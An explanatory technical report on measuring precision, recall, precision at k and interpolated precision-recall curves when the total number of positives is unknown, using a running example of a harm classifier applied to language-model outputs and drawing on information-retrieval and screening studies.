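# Evaluating classifiers when the total number of positives is unknown

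## Why recall needs a total that is often unknown

A binary classifier sorts items into those that belong to a class of interest and those that don't. Spam filters classify email, search tools classify the documents in a lawsuit, and AI companies use classifiers to catch harmful answers from their language models. An item that truly belongs to the class is a positive, even if the classifier misses it. The two main measures of a classifier's performance are precision, the share of selected items that are positives, and recall, the share of all positives that the classifier selected. Reviewers can measure precision by reading the selected items. To measure recall, they also need to know how many positives the classifier missed, and in most large collections nobody knows that number.

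### Scores, thresholds and the confusion matrix

Most classifiers give each item a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the item is to be a positive. The operator then chooses a threshold. Items that score at or above it are flagged items, and the others are rejected items. The flagged items are therefore the top of a ranking by score. Raising the threshold shortens the list of flagged items, which usually raises precision but can never raise recall, because a shorter list cannot hold more positives than the longer list that contains it. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, treat the threshold as a deliberate choice by the platform that trades lawful posts wrongly removed against illegal posts left up.

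Suppose a company runs a harm classifier over 1,000,000 outputs of a language model. The classifier flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers read all 10,000 and confirm that 6,000 are harmful. Crossing the classifier's decision with the truth gives four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | true positives: 6,000 | false negatives: unknown | R: unknown |
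| Harmless | false positives: 4,000 | true negatives: unknown | unknown |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

R stands for total positives, the number of harmful outputs in the whole collection, found or not. The three basic quantities follow from the table:

precision = true positives / flagged items = 6,000 / 10,000 = 60%

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 6,000 / R

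prevalence = R / all items = R / 1,000,000

Filling in the bottom row of the table takes no human labour. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) describe a setting in which the classifier's decision is available for every item in the collection, but the true label is available only for items that someone has audited. Checking the flagged items therefore fills the left-hand column, but only the total of the middle column is known. The company would need just one more number, R, to complete the table. The false negatives would then be R − 6,000 and the true negatives 996,000 − R.

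### One flagged pile, three possible totals

These three values of R all fit what the reviewers found. The missed-positive rate in the fourth column is the share of rejected items that are positives.

| R | Prevalence | Harmful outputs missed | Missed-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.6% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 12,000 | 1.2% | 6,000 | 0.6% | 50% |
| 60,000 | 6.0% | 54,000 | 5.5% | 10% |

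In every row, precision is 60% and the reviewers would have given the same labels to the same 10,000 outputs. R could be anywhere from 6,000 to 996,000, so recall could be anywhere from 100% down to 0.6%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels on flagged items alone cannot rule out the low end of that recall range. Casually browsing the rejected outputs would not help much either. In the middle row, only about one in 165 of them is harmful, so a reader could easily conclude that the classifier was nearly perfect when it had missed half of the harmful outputs.

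Lawyers made roughly this mistake in a well-known experiment. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied IBM's search system STAIRS on just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, assembled for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The two principal defence attorneys wrote 51 information requests, and paralegals ran and revised the searches. Each search continued until the attorney stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, which meant believing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron calculated precision and recall for 40 of the requests. Precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%, with recall as low as 2.8% for one request.

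Blair and Maron's explanation is that the users had seen only the retrieved documents, about four in five of which were relevant. They also tested whether the attorneys took high precision as a sign of high recall. Requests that an attorney accepted without revision had higher precision (85.4%) than the overall average, but the difference was not statistically significant. This explanation of the attorneys' confidence therefore remains a conjecture, though they did overestimate recall.

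The same gap appears with current tools. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a 7-billion-parameter language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Measured against the employers' remote-work field, the model made about 300 false positives and missed about 2,600 remote jobs, or 55% of them. The text of the postings showed that 86% of the apparent false positives were in fact remote, so anyone who checked only the flagged postings would have thought the model excellent. The jobs it missed paid about 8% more than otherwise comparable jobs it caught, because it tended to catch short postings that announced remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once. Confirmed positives can therefore be a poor guide to both the number and the kind of positives still missing.

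### Why the positives go uncounted

The most obvious obstacle is the number of items to read. At 30 seconds an item, one person could read the 10,000 flagged outputs in the example in about 83 hours, but the 990,000 rejected ones would take 8,250 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

Evaluators can label a random sample of the rejected items instead of all of them, but positives are often so rare that a small sample contains few or none. Wei and colleagues give 1 in 1,000 as a typical rate for violations that a platform's moderation has failed to catch. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 rejected posts contains one violation on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. Blair and Maron had the same problem in 1985. For most of their requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, and they judged that a sample of the entire database could not be both small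 enough to manage and large enough for a confident estimate.

New items also keep arriving. Social media platforms take in millions of pieces of content a day, as Wei and colleagues note, and the mix of what people post changes. Even a careful count of R covers only one period, and the recall computed from it may not hold for the next.

The total is even harder to establish in red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. The company in the example has a fixed set of outputs, so it could find R by paying for enough labels. A red team searches the set of all possible inputs, which has no list to work through. Drawing a random sample from that set requires first deciding how likely each input should be, and prevalence has no definite value until someone makes that decision.

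An evaluator can avoid the problem of an unknown total by building the test set. Someone who writes 500 harmful test cases and 500 harmless ones knows R exactly and can measure recall on that set directly. However, the evaluator then also chooses the prevalence, which affects precision because adding harmless items for each harmful one increases the number of false flags for each correct one. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety classifier in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, measures recall and the false-positive rate on constructed sets, then recomputes precision for assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. Recall is then measured directly and precision depends on an assumption, the reverse of the running example. Recall on the constructed set applies to real traffic only to the extent that the test cases resemble the harmful items found there.

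### Two errors that pull recall in opposite directions

Evaluators who lack R often put the number of known positives in its place. Two different things can then go wrong.

Some positives were never found by anyone, so they are missing from the total. Suppose the company in the example adds to its 6,000 confirmed harmful outputs another 1,500 that the classifier missed and users reported. It then computes recall as 6,000 / 7,500, or 80%. If the true R is 12,000, recall is actually 50%. A total that is too low always makes recall look too high. Blair and Maron acknowledge a small error of this kind in their 20% figure. To get usable samples, they searched only the parts of the database that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. Their total left out any relevant documents elsewhere, so their figures are maximum values for recall.

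Other positives are among the flagged outputs, but nobody has judged them. Suppose the reviewers stop after 7,000 of the 10,000 flagged outputs, having confirmed 4,200 as harmful, and the company counts the unread 3,000 as harmless. It would then calculate precision as 42%. If the unread outputs are harmful at the same rate as the reviewed ones, 1,800 of them are harmful and the true precision is still 60%. This error lowers recall too. Even if the company knew of every harmful output except those 1,800, it would calculate recall as 4,200 / 10,200, or about 41%, when the true recall is 50%.

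The errors often occur together. With 4,200 confirmed outputs and 1,500 user reports, the company would publish a recall of 74%. This is too high because leaving undiscovered harmful outputs out of the total raises recall more than leaving out unconfirmed hits lowers it. With other numbers, the published figure could be too low. The errors also need different remedies. Reading the remaining 3,000 flagged outputs would remove the second error but would not find any of the 4,500 undiscovered harmful outputs.

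Both errors come from treating "no label" as "negative", which is hard to avoid when negatives are difficult to confirm. Information retrieval has long relied on judgment pools, in which assessors label only the top results of several systems and the remaining results count as irrelevant. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) gives the example of predicting diabetes from health-insurance records. Many diabetics are undiagnosed, so a missing diabetes code does not show that a patient is healthy. If it were treated as a negative label, an undiagnosed diabetic whom the classifier correctly flagged would count as a false positive, and one it missed would count as a true negative.

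### Which published figures depend on R

Recall is the obvious case, but several common summary figures have R somewhere in the denominator. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. *Evaluation Evaluation a Monte Carlo study* (2015) describes it in a way that makes the dependence easier to see: F1 divides the true positives by the mean of the number of flagged items and the number of real positives. In the notation used here,

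F1 = 2 × true positives / (flagged items + R)

Average precision scores a ranked list. The evaluator notes the precision at the rank of each positive retrieved, adds these values up and divides by R, the total number of positives. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a section of a textbook on information retrieval, specifies that a positive the system never retrieves contributes zero to the sum. That positive still counts in R. A precision-recall curve also depends on R, because the horizontal position of each point is the number of positives found so far divided by R.

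The table below shows these figures for each of the three totals in the running example. For average precision, we assume that the 10,000 flagged outputs are the whole retrieved list and that the precisions at the 6,000 confirmed positives average 70%, so they add up to 4,200.

| Figure | Calculation | R = 6,000 | R = 12,000 | R = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 6,000 / 10,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
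| F1 | 12,000 / (10,000 + R) | 75% | 55% | 17% |
| Average precision | 4,200 / R | 70% | 35% | 7% |
| Accuracy | (1,002,000 − R) / 1,000,000 | 99.6% | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| False-positive rate | 4,000 / (1,000,000 − R) | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.43% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, both formally depend on R. But R barely affects them when harmless items vastly outnumber positives, so they are easy to estimate and nearly useless for detecting missed positives. *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, from the same textbook, notes that when over 99.9% of documents are irrelevant, a system can achieve high accuracy by rejecting every document.

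Wei and colleagues show the effect on real comments with a filter built from ten keywords. They ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, each already rated for toxicity by at least ten annotators. The filter removed 57,000 comments with a precision of 58%, close to the running example. Because every comment had been rated, they could also compute recall, which was 33%, so about 67,000 of the 100,000 toxic comments had stayed up. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but a filter that removed nothing would have had an accuracy of about 94%. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, and Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read this as precision and recall for this reason.

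Precision can be estimated without knowing the total number of positives, provided that reviewers label the flagged items or a random sample of them. Precision at k, the share of positives among the k highest-ranked items, doesn't require even an estimate of the total, which *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* lists as the measure's advantage.

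## Precision at k

To compute precision at k, reviewers label the k highest-ranked items and divide the number of positives among them by k. *Information Retrieval on the web and its evaluation* (2012) gives the example of a system that retrieves ten documents from a corpus of one million. Eight of the ten are relevant, so precision at 10 is 0.8. The corpus has 162 known relevant documents, so recall at 10 is 8/162, or about 0.05. If reviewers later found another 162 relevant documents outside the top ten, recall at 10 would halve, but precision at 10 would still be 0.8.

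Macskassy, in *Significance Testing against the Random Model for Scoring Models on Top k*, gives two reasons for using a measure like precision at k. The entire corpus may be unknown, as with the web, or the reader may have time for only a few items, like an investor choosing among the day's financial news. In both cases, the total number of positives, R, still affects how high the score can go and how to interpret it.

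### The best possible score and the score of a random ranking

The top k cannot contain more than k positives, and it cannot contain more positives than exist. The highest possible precision at k is therefore

ceiling = min(1, R / k)

*Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* points out that if a collection has only 8 relevant documents, even a perfect system scores just 0.4 at k = 20. A score of 0.4 could therefore come from a perfect ranking of a collection with 8 positives or a mediocre ranking of a collection with 8,000. The order of the labels gives some indication of which, since a classifier that ranks eight positives first and then twelve negatives has probably run out of positives it can recognise. But the collection could contain other positives that it doesn't recognise, ranked thousands of places lower, without changing the top 20.

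R also determines how well a random ranking would do. On average, a random top k contains positives at the same rate as the whole collection, so its expected precision is the prevalence. Macskassy reanalyses two studies of software that matched conference papers to reviewers, and the study with the lower score had the larger improvement over chance. In the first study, an average of 47 out of 117 papers were relevant to a reviewer, so a random ranking would score 0.40, and the software's precision at 10 of 0.57 was about 1.4 times as high. In the second, an average of 18 out of 256 papers were relevant, so a random ranking would score 0.07, and the weakest version of the software scored three times that, at 0.21.

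Luck matters more when k is small. Macskassy's test models a random top k as k items drawn without replacement from a collection whose size and number of positives, R, are known. One of his data sets has 16,769 news stories, of which 3,123 preceded an unusually large move in a company's share price. A random top 100 would contain 18.6 of these on average, and fewer than one random ranking in a thousand would contain more than 31. Three classifiers found 32, 39 and 45, so all three had clearly learned something. In the top 5, the same classifiers found 2, 4 and 0. Nearly a quarter of random rankings would have at least 2 positives in the top 5, so finding 2 is weak evidence that a classifier has learned anything.

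An evaluator who doesn't know R can't run this test exactly, but a rough upper limit on prevalence is often enough. Macskassy notes that if fewer than 100 items in a million are positive, even one positive in the top 10 would be very unlikely by chance.

R-precision sets k equal to R, the total number of positives, so a perfect ranking scores 1 for any R. Precision and recall are then equal, because both are the number of positives in the top R divided by R. If a collection has 8 positives and 6 of them are in the top 8, R-precision is 0.75. However, the evaluator has to know R, and using the number of known positives instead puts the cut-off in the wrong place.

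Suppose the company in the running example assumes that R is 6,000, the number of confirmed harmful outputs, and finds 4,180 of these among the top 6,000 outputs. It would report an R-precision of 70%. If R is really 12,000, the company should have looked at the top 12,000 outputs. The first 10,000 contain 6,000 harmful outputs and the next 2,000 can add at most 2,000 more, so the true R-precision is between 50% and 67%.

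### Averages and comparisons over time

The maximum possible precision at k varies with R, so averaging precision at k over several queries or harm categories can be misleading. Suppose two classifiers each rank a model's outputs separately for three categories of harm, and reviewers label the top 100 in every ranking.

| Category | R | Ceiling | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
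| Harassment | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mean | | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Classifier A has the higher mean, even though its top 100 lists leave out 30 of the 40 self-harm outputs and 8 of the 10 weapons outputs. Classifier B leaves out only two self-harm outputs and no weapons outputs. Harassment dominates the mean because it is the only category in which a classifier can score above 0.4. B's score of 0.10 on weapons is the highest possible, since there are only 10 weapons outputs, but without the column for R it would look like B's worst result.

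Scores for small categories are also noisier. Robertson (2007), in *On Document Populations and Measures of IR Effectiveness*, argues that a measurement based on 20 relevant documents deserves more confidence than one based on two, and that simply averaging them adds the noise in the second to the first. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* calls precision at k the least stable of the commonly used measures.

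The same problem arises when one classifier handles changing traffic. For a fixed threshold, Robertson gives the standard formula, which in this report's terms is

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

A company that sees its precision at k fall from one month to the next can't conclude that the classifier has got worse, because harmful outputs may have become rarer. In the version of the running example where R is 12,000, the classifier has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.405%. If harmful outputs became ten times rarer and the classifier remained just as good at telling them from harmless ones, the same threshold would flag 600 harmful outputs and about 4,040 harmless ones, and precision would fall from 60% to 13%. If the company always reviewed the top 10,000 outputs instead, precision could not exceed 12%, because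 only 1,200 harmful outputs would exist. Robertson adds that the classifier's scores might themselves change with prevalence, but he considers it extremely unlikely that this would cancel the effect.

Precision at k usually rises with the size of the collection, even when prevalence is constant. Robertson simulated a topic with 128 relevant documents and 12.8 million irrelevant ones, then drew smaller samples with the same prevalence. Precision at 10 was 0.400 for the full collection, but averaged 0.258 for samples an eighth of the size and 0.152 for samples a thirty-second of the size. Cormack, Lhotak and Palmer (1999), in *Estimating Precision by Random Sampling*, attribute the rise to systems returning documents in order of likely relevance. A larger collection has more very high-scoring documents to fill the same ten places.

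When Robertson instead scaled the cut-off with collection size, from the top 320 documents in the full collection to the top 10 in the smallest samples, precision stayed at about 0.15. A company comparing a day's outputs with a month's should likewise review the same proportion of each. *On Retrieval Properties of Samples of Large Collections* shows mathematically that precision at k typically increases with collection size, but that some distributions of scores are exceptions.

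### Comparing two classifiers without R

Two classifiers that run on the same collection have the same R, so it cancels when one recall is divided by the other:

recall of new / recall of old = (true positives of new / R) / (true positives of old / R) = true positives of new / true positives of old

Suppose the company tries a new classifier on its 1,000,000 outputs. It flags 15,000 of them, and reviewers confirm 7,200 as harmful. Its precision is 48%, compared with 60% for the old classifier, but its recall is 7,200 / 6,000 = 1.2 times as high. This ratio is the same for every possible R, but the difference in recall depends on R. If R is 12,000, recall rises from 50% to 60%, but if R is 60,000, it rises only from 10% to 12%.

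If two classifiers each flag k items from the same collection, the ratio of their precisions at k equals the ratio of their recalls at k, because k and the total number of positives both cancel. Comparing their precision therefore also compares their recall.

Pantel, Ravichandran and Hovy, in *Towards Terascale Knowledge Acquisition*, used this relative recall to compare two programs that extracted facts such as "salmon is a fish" from newspaper text. Because nobody could count all such facts in the corpus, they estimated how many correct facts each program found, multiplying its precision on a sample by the size of its output. On a 15-megabyte corpus, the program that relied on simple text patterns had about six times the recall of the one that used grammatical analysis. But the sample included only the three highest-ranked facts for each of 50 words per program and corpus. If lower-ranked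 facts were less accurate, applying the sample's precision to the whole output would overstate the number of correct facts, possibly by a different factor for each program.

Medical researchers use the same cancellation. In many screening trials, only people who test positive have the invasive procedure that establishes whether they have the disease, so nobody knows how many cases the test missed. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) describes trials that randomly assign participants to one of two tests. With groups of equal size, the ratio of detected cases estimates the ratio of the tests' recalls, which doctors call sensitivities. This works only if the disease is equally common in both groups.

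Prevalence may have differed between the two groups in a Dutch trial of cervical cancer screening, which compared samples that women collected themselves with samples collected by a provider. More women withdrew from the provider group, and women who avoid screening tend to be at higher risk. If prevalence among the women screened in one group were three quarters of that in the other, two equally good tests would appear to differ by a third.

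Van de Ven and colleagues propose giving everyone who tests positive the other test as well. They then divide the share of the second test's confirmed cases that the first also detects by the share of the first test's confirmed cases that the second also detects. This gives the ratio of the first test's sensitivity to the second's without requiring equal prevalence. A company that sends half its traffic through an old filter and half through a new one could do the same by running both filters on everything that either one flags. The method still assumes that each filter's recall and the overlap between the filters are the same in both halves.

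Absolute recall remains almost entirely unknown even when relative recall is known. Suppose 5,000 harmful outputs appear in both the old and the new classifier's confirmed lists. Together the classifiers have found 6,000 + 7,200 − 5,000 = 8,200 different harmful outputs, so R is at least 8,200. The old classifier's recall is then at most 73% and the new one's at most 88%. But both could be missing the same items. For instance, if both learned from English examples, they might miss harmful outputs in other languages, and the ratio of 1.2 would be the same whether there were ten such outputs or 50,000.

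### When only part of the top k has labels

Reviewers can estimate precision at k from a random sample of the top k. Each label in the sample is positive with probability p, the true precision, so the estimate from n labels has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side. The number of labels needed for a margin of error ε is therefore

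n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / ε²

In *Estimating Precisions for Multiple Binary Classifiers Under Limited Samples*, Tripathi, Jagannathan and Dhamodharaswamy calculate that estimating precision with a margin of three percentage points takes 1,068 labels in the worst case, when precision is 50%, and 385 if precision is at least 90%. The company in the running example would need about 1,025 labels instead of 10,000. The size of the flagged pile barely matters, so ten million items would require about the same number of labels.

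Tripathi and colleagues also show how to reuse labels when classifiers overlap. Suppose reviewers have labelled a random 1,000 of the old classifier's 10,000 flagged outputs, and a second classifier flags 8,000 outputs, including 6,000 that the old one also flagged. About 600 of the labels will fall in the overlap. Reviewers can then label a random 200 of the 2,000 outputs that only the second classifier flagged, so that both parts are sampled at the same rate. This gives them about 800 usable labels for the second classifier, only 200 of which are new. In simulations with varying overlaps, the method reduced the sample needed for the second classifier by a third on average.

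Sampling error in the precision estimates carries over into relative recall. If the company labelled 1,000 random outputs that each classifier flagged and found precisions of 60% and 48%, the estimated ratio of 1.2 would have a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 1.3.

These intervals are valid only if the labelled items are a random selection. Reviewers often have other reasons for leaving items unlabelled: they may work down from the top and run out of time, or skip outputs in a language they don't read. In that case, the safe approach is to calculate precision twice, first counting every unjudged item as a negative and then counting every one as a positive:

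lower bound = confirmed positives / k

upper bound = (confirmed positives + unjudged items) / k

Reviewers judged 7,000 of the top 10,000 outputs and confirmed 4,200 as harmful, so precision at 10,000 is between 42% and 72%. Knowing R, the total number of positives, could lower the upper bound, since the top k can't contain more than R positives. When comparing two classifiers at the same k, reviewers can ignore any unjudged item that appears in both top-k lists, because it adds the same amount to both scores.

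The bounds assume nothing about the missing labels, so they are very wide for small samples. If reviewers label a random 1,068 outputs and confirm 641, the estimate is 60%, plus or minus three points, but the bounds run from 6% to 96%. When the missing labels are not random, an evaluator should report the bounds and keep them when averaging. Park's *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision* notes that, for a related measure, averaging over queries tends to hide this uncertainty.

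### Choosing k as a review budget

A team that can read only a certain number of items, such as one working through a review queue on a large platform, can set k to that number. Precision at k times k is then the number of harmful items the team will find. But to decide whether a larger budget would be worthwhile, the team needs the precision of the additional items. Suppose the 6,000 harmful outputs in the running example are distributed as follows.

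| Ranks | Harmful outputs | Precision within these ranks | Precision at k so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2,000 | 1,460 | 73% | 73% |
| 2,001–4,000 | 1,420 | 71% | 72% |
| 4,001–6,000 | 1,300 | 65% | 70% |
| 6,001–8,000 | 1,020 | 51% | 65% |
| 8,001–10,000 | 800 | 40% | 60% |

Precision at 10,000 is 60%, but only 40% of the last 2,000 outputs were harmful. Precision at k falls slowly as k grows because it still includes the easy cases at the top. Reviewers who stopped after the top 6,000 would find 70% precision, and would overestimate if they applied that figure to all 10,000.

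The band precisions show how quickly positives thin out in the ranks already labelled, but extending that trend can't show that the search is nearly complete. Suppose the company pays for another 10,000 labels and the rate keeps falling by about ten points per band, so that the next three bands contain 600, 400 and 200 harmful outputs. The last 4,000 outputs it reads contain 20 more, bringing the total found to 7,220. Those 20 are 0.5% of the 4,000, and 980,000 outputs remain unread. If 0.5% of the unread outputs are also harmful, another 4,900 are undiscovered and recall is about 60%. If none are harmful, recall is 100%. The first 20,000 labels are identical in both cases, so the company could distinguish them only by labelling outputs from lower ranks.

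Assessors sometimes use up their judging budget while positives are still easy to find. This happened in 2021 at TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations of search systems, when the organisers of one track moved to a much larger corpus. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022), in *Too Many Relevants*, report that most topics had so many relevant documents that the assessors exceeded their budget before finding an adequate sample of them. Many relevant documents probably remain among those that nobody judged. In such a collection, a good system can fill its top ten with relevant documents and score a perfect 1.0 for precision at k = 10, although its recall would be only 1% if the topic had 1,000 relevant documents.

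## Interpolated precision-recall curves and the 11-point measure

A precision-recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal axis for every cut-off in a ranking, whereas precision at k describes only one cut-off. Recall depends on R, the total number of positives, so an error in R distorts the whole curve and any score calculated from it.

### Drawing the curve

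In *Modern Information Retrieval*, Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto use the example of a search that returns 15 documents, with relevant ones at ranks 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. Their collection contains another five relevant documents that the search never returns, so R = 10. The arithmetic is easier to follow without those five, which makes R = 5. The table shows both cases.

| Rank of positive | Positives so far | Precision | Recall if R = 5 | Recall if R = 10 |
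|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A line through all 15 ranks has a sawtooth shape. Each negative lowers precision without changing recall, so the line drops vertically. Each positive raises recall, which moves the line right, and also raises precision unless it was already 1, which moves the line up. In the example with R = 5, precision starts at 1.00, falls to 0.50 at rank 2 and rises to 0.67 at rank 3. It then falls to 0.40 by rank 5 and rises to 0.50 at rank 6.

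Interpolation removes the teeth. The interpolated precision at a recall level r is the highest precision at that level or at any higher one:

p_interp(r) = max of p(r') over all r' ≥ r

The resulting line never rises as recall increases. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* justifies the rule by arguing that almost anyone would look at a few more documents if doing so raised the share of relevant ones among those viewed. This argument is reasonable when the better cut-off is two or three documents away, but less convincing when it is hundreds away, because the reader would have to know in advance that reading on would raise precision. An interpolated curve therefore shows the best results available to a reader who always knows where to stop.

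The rule also gives a value at recall 0, where ordinary precision is undefined. Every point on the curve has recall of at least 0, so the interpolated precision at 0 is the highest precision anywhere in the ranking. If the top-ranked item is a positive, that value is 1.

### The 11-point measure and average precision

Evaluators usually want to average curves over many queries, but queries with different numbers of relevant documents have points at different recall levels. Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto's second query has only three relevant documents, at ranks 3, 8 and 15, so its points are at recalls of 0.33, 0.67 and 1.0. The first query has no points at 0.33 or 0.67. *Common Evaluation Measures*, a guide to how TREC scores search systems, solves this by taking each curve's interpolated precision at the same eleven recall levels, from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The second query then has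 a value of 0.33 at the first four levels, 0.25 at the next three and 0.20 at the last four.

The 11-point measure is the mean of the eleven values. For the first query with R = 5, it is

(3 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.67 + 2 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.33) / 11 = 6.8 / 11 = 0.618

Average precision, the sum of the precisions at the retrieved positives divided by R, needs neither interpolation nor fixed recall levels:

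(1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.33) / 5 = 2.9 / 5 = 0.58

This is approximately the area under the original saw-tooth curve.

The 11-point measure was the traditional way to reduce a curve to a few numbers. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* gives the example of the first eight TREC ad hoc evaluations, in which systems answered new queries on a fixed collection of documents. In *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)*, Harman selected the best runs (a run is one system's results for all the queries) for her graphs by their 11-point averages. The following year, NIST, the US standards agency that organises TREC, chose the runs by average precision instead, but still published the eleven values and the curves drawn from them. Mean average precision (MAP), the mean of average precision over all queries, later became the most common single figure at TREC.

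At TREC-2, NIST described average precision as the sum of the precisions divided by the number of relevant documents retrieved, rather than by R, the number in the collection. With that formula, the example would score 0.58 for any value of R, and a system that returned one relevant document and nothing else would score a perfect 1. The wording was probably a mistake, because the average precisions in the TREC-2 results are slightly lower than the means of the eleven values beside them, and dividing by a smaller number would probably have made them considerably higher. *Common Evaluation Measures* gives the correct rule, which counts the precision for each unretrieved relevant document as zero.

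### A larger total squeezes the curve to the left

Now suppose the other five relevant documents do exist and the search missed them, as in the textbook's version. The ranking is the same, but R is 10. The eleven values change as follows.

| Recall level | Interpolated precision, R = 5 | Interpolated precision, R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
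| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The 11-point measure falls from 0.618 to 3.9 / 11 = 0.355, and average precision falls from 0.58 to 2.9 / 10 = 0.29. Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto print 0.28 because they round down. Precision at 10 stays at 0.4.

Every point on the curve keeps its height and moves to half its former recall. The part of the curve that used to span the whole width of the graph now ends at a recall of 0.5, and the five levels beyond that are 0 because the search never reached them. In general, if the true total is c times the one used to draw the curve, and the extra positives are all outside the ranked list, then

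corrected p_interp(r) = published p_interp(c × r)

for every recall level up to 1/c, and 0 after that. A reader can check this in the table. With c = 2, the R = 10 value at a recall of 0.3 is the R = 5 value at 0.6, which is 0.50.

The formula can also be used to correct a published table. NIST lists the eleven values for INQ001, a TREC-2 run by the University of Massachusetts, averaged over 50 queries. They start at 0.83 and fall to 0.01, with a mean of 0.371. Suppose the assessors had found only half of the relevant documents for each query, and the 1,000 documents the system returned per query included none of the missing ones. The corrected value at a recall of 0.1 would be the published value at 0.2, the corrected value at 0.2 would be the published value at 0.4, and so on. The mean would fall to 0.209. Average precision would fall by exactly half, from 0.356 to 0.178.

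When queries have different totals, those with few known positives contribute much of the averaged curve's precision at high recall. Averaging the two textbook queries, which have totals of 10 and 3, gives a precision of 0.10 at a recall of 1.0, all of it from the second query. If that query really had 30 relevant documents and the search had missed 27 of them, the correct averaged curve would be 0 from a recall of 0.6 onwards, and the 0.10 would be a result of undercounting the relevant documents.

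Suppose that the top-ranked output in the running example is harmful and that harmful outputs are spread evenly within each band of 2,000 ranks. The harm classifier's 11-point measure is then 72%, 40% and 14.5% when the total number of harmful outputs, R, is 6,000, 12,000 and 60,000. It falls more slowly than average precision, which drops from 70% to 7%, because interpolated precision at a recall of 0 stays at 100%. When R is 60,000, that 100% contributes 9.1 of the 14.5 percentage points, and it depends only on the top-ranked output. The remaining 5.5 points come from interpolated precision at a recall of 0.1, which the classifier reaches only at the last of the 6,000 harmful outputs it finds.

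The 11-point measure also changes in jumps. If R were 60,001 instead of 60,000, recall would end just below 10%, the interpolated precision at 10% recall would be 0, and the measure would fall to 9.1%. One more undiscovered output would therefore lower the score by more than a third, but it would hardly change average precision.

### How a larger total can reverse a comparison

An unknown R matters more for the 11-point measure than for average precision on a single query. R scales every system's average precision on that query by the same proportion, so evaluators can tell which system is better without knowing R. The 11-point measure doesn't scale this way.

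Suppose two systems each find ten positives for a query. System A has them at ranks 1 and 12 to 20, and system B has them at ranks 2 to 4 and 8 to 14. B finds its tenth positive six ranks earlier, and A's only advantage is that its top-ranked item is a positive.

For A, interpolated precision is 1.00 up to the first positive and 0.50 from there to the tenth, because precision reaches 0.50 at rank 20. For B, it is 0.75 up to the third positive and 0.71 from there to the tenth. If these ten are the only positives, B scores higher on the 11-point measure, because A has a value of 1.00 at two recall levels and 0.50 at nine, while B has 0.75 at four and 0.71 at seven.

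If R is 100, both systems reach a recall of only 0.1. At that level, the interpolated precision is 0.50 for A and 0.71 for B. At a recall of 0, it is still 1.00 for A and 0.75 for B. It is 0 at the other nine recall levels, so A scores higher, with 1.50 / 11 compared with 1.46 / 11 for B.

| R | 11-point, A | 11-point, B | Average precision, A | Average precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.591 | 0.727 | 0.422 | 0.628 |
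| 50 | 0.182 | 0.198 | 0.084 | 0.126 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.042 | 0.063 |
| 200 | 0.091 | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.031 |

B has the higher 11-point score when R is at most 50, and A has the higher score when R is larger. The order changes because the value at a recall of 0 doesn't depend on R, while the other ten values drop to 0 one after another as R grows. Once R exceeds 100, only the value at a recall of 0 is nonzero, so the score is the highest precision in the ranking divided by 11.

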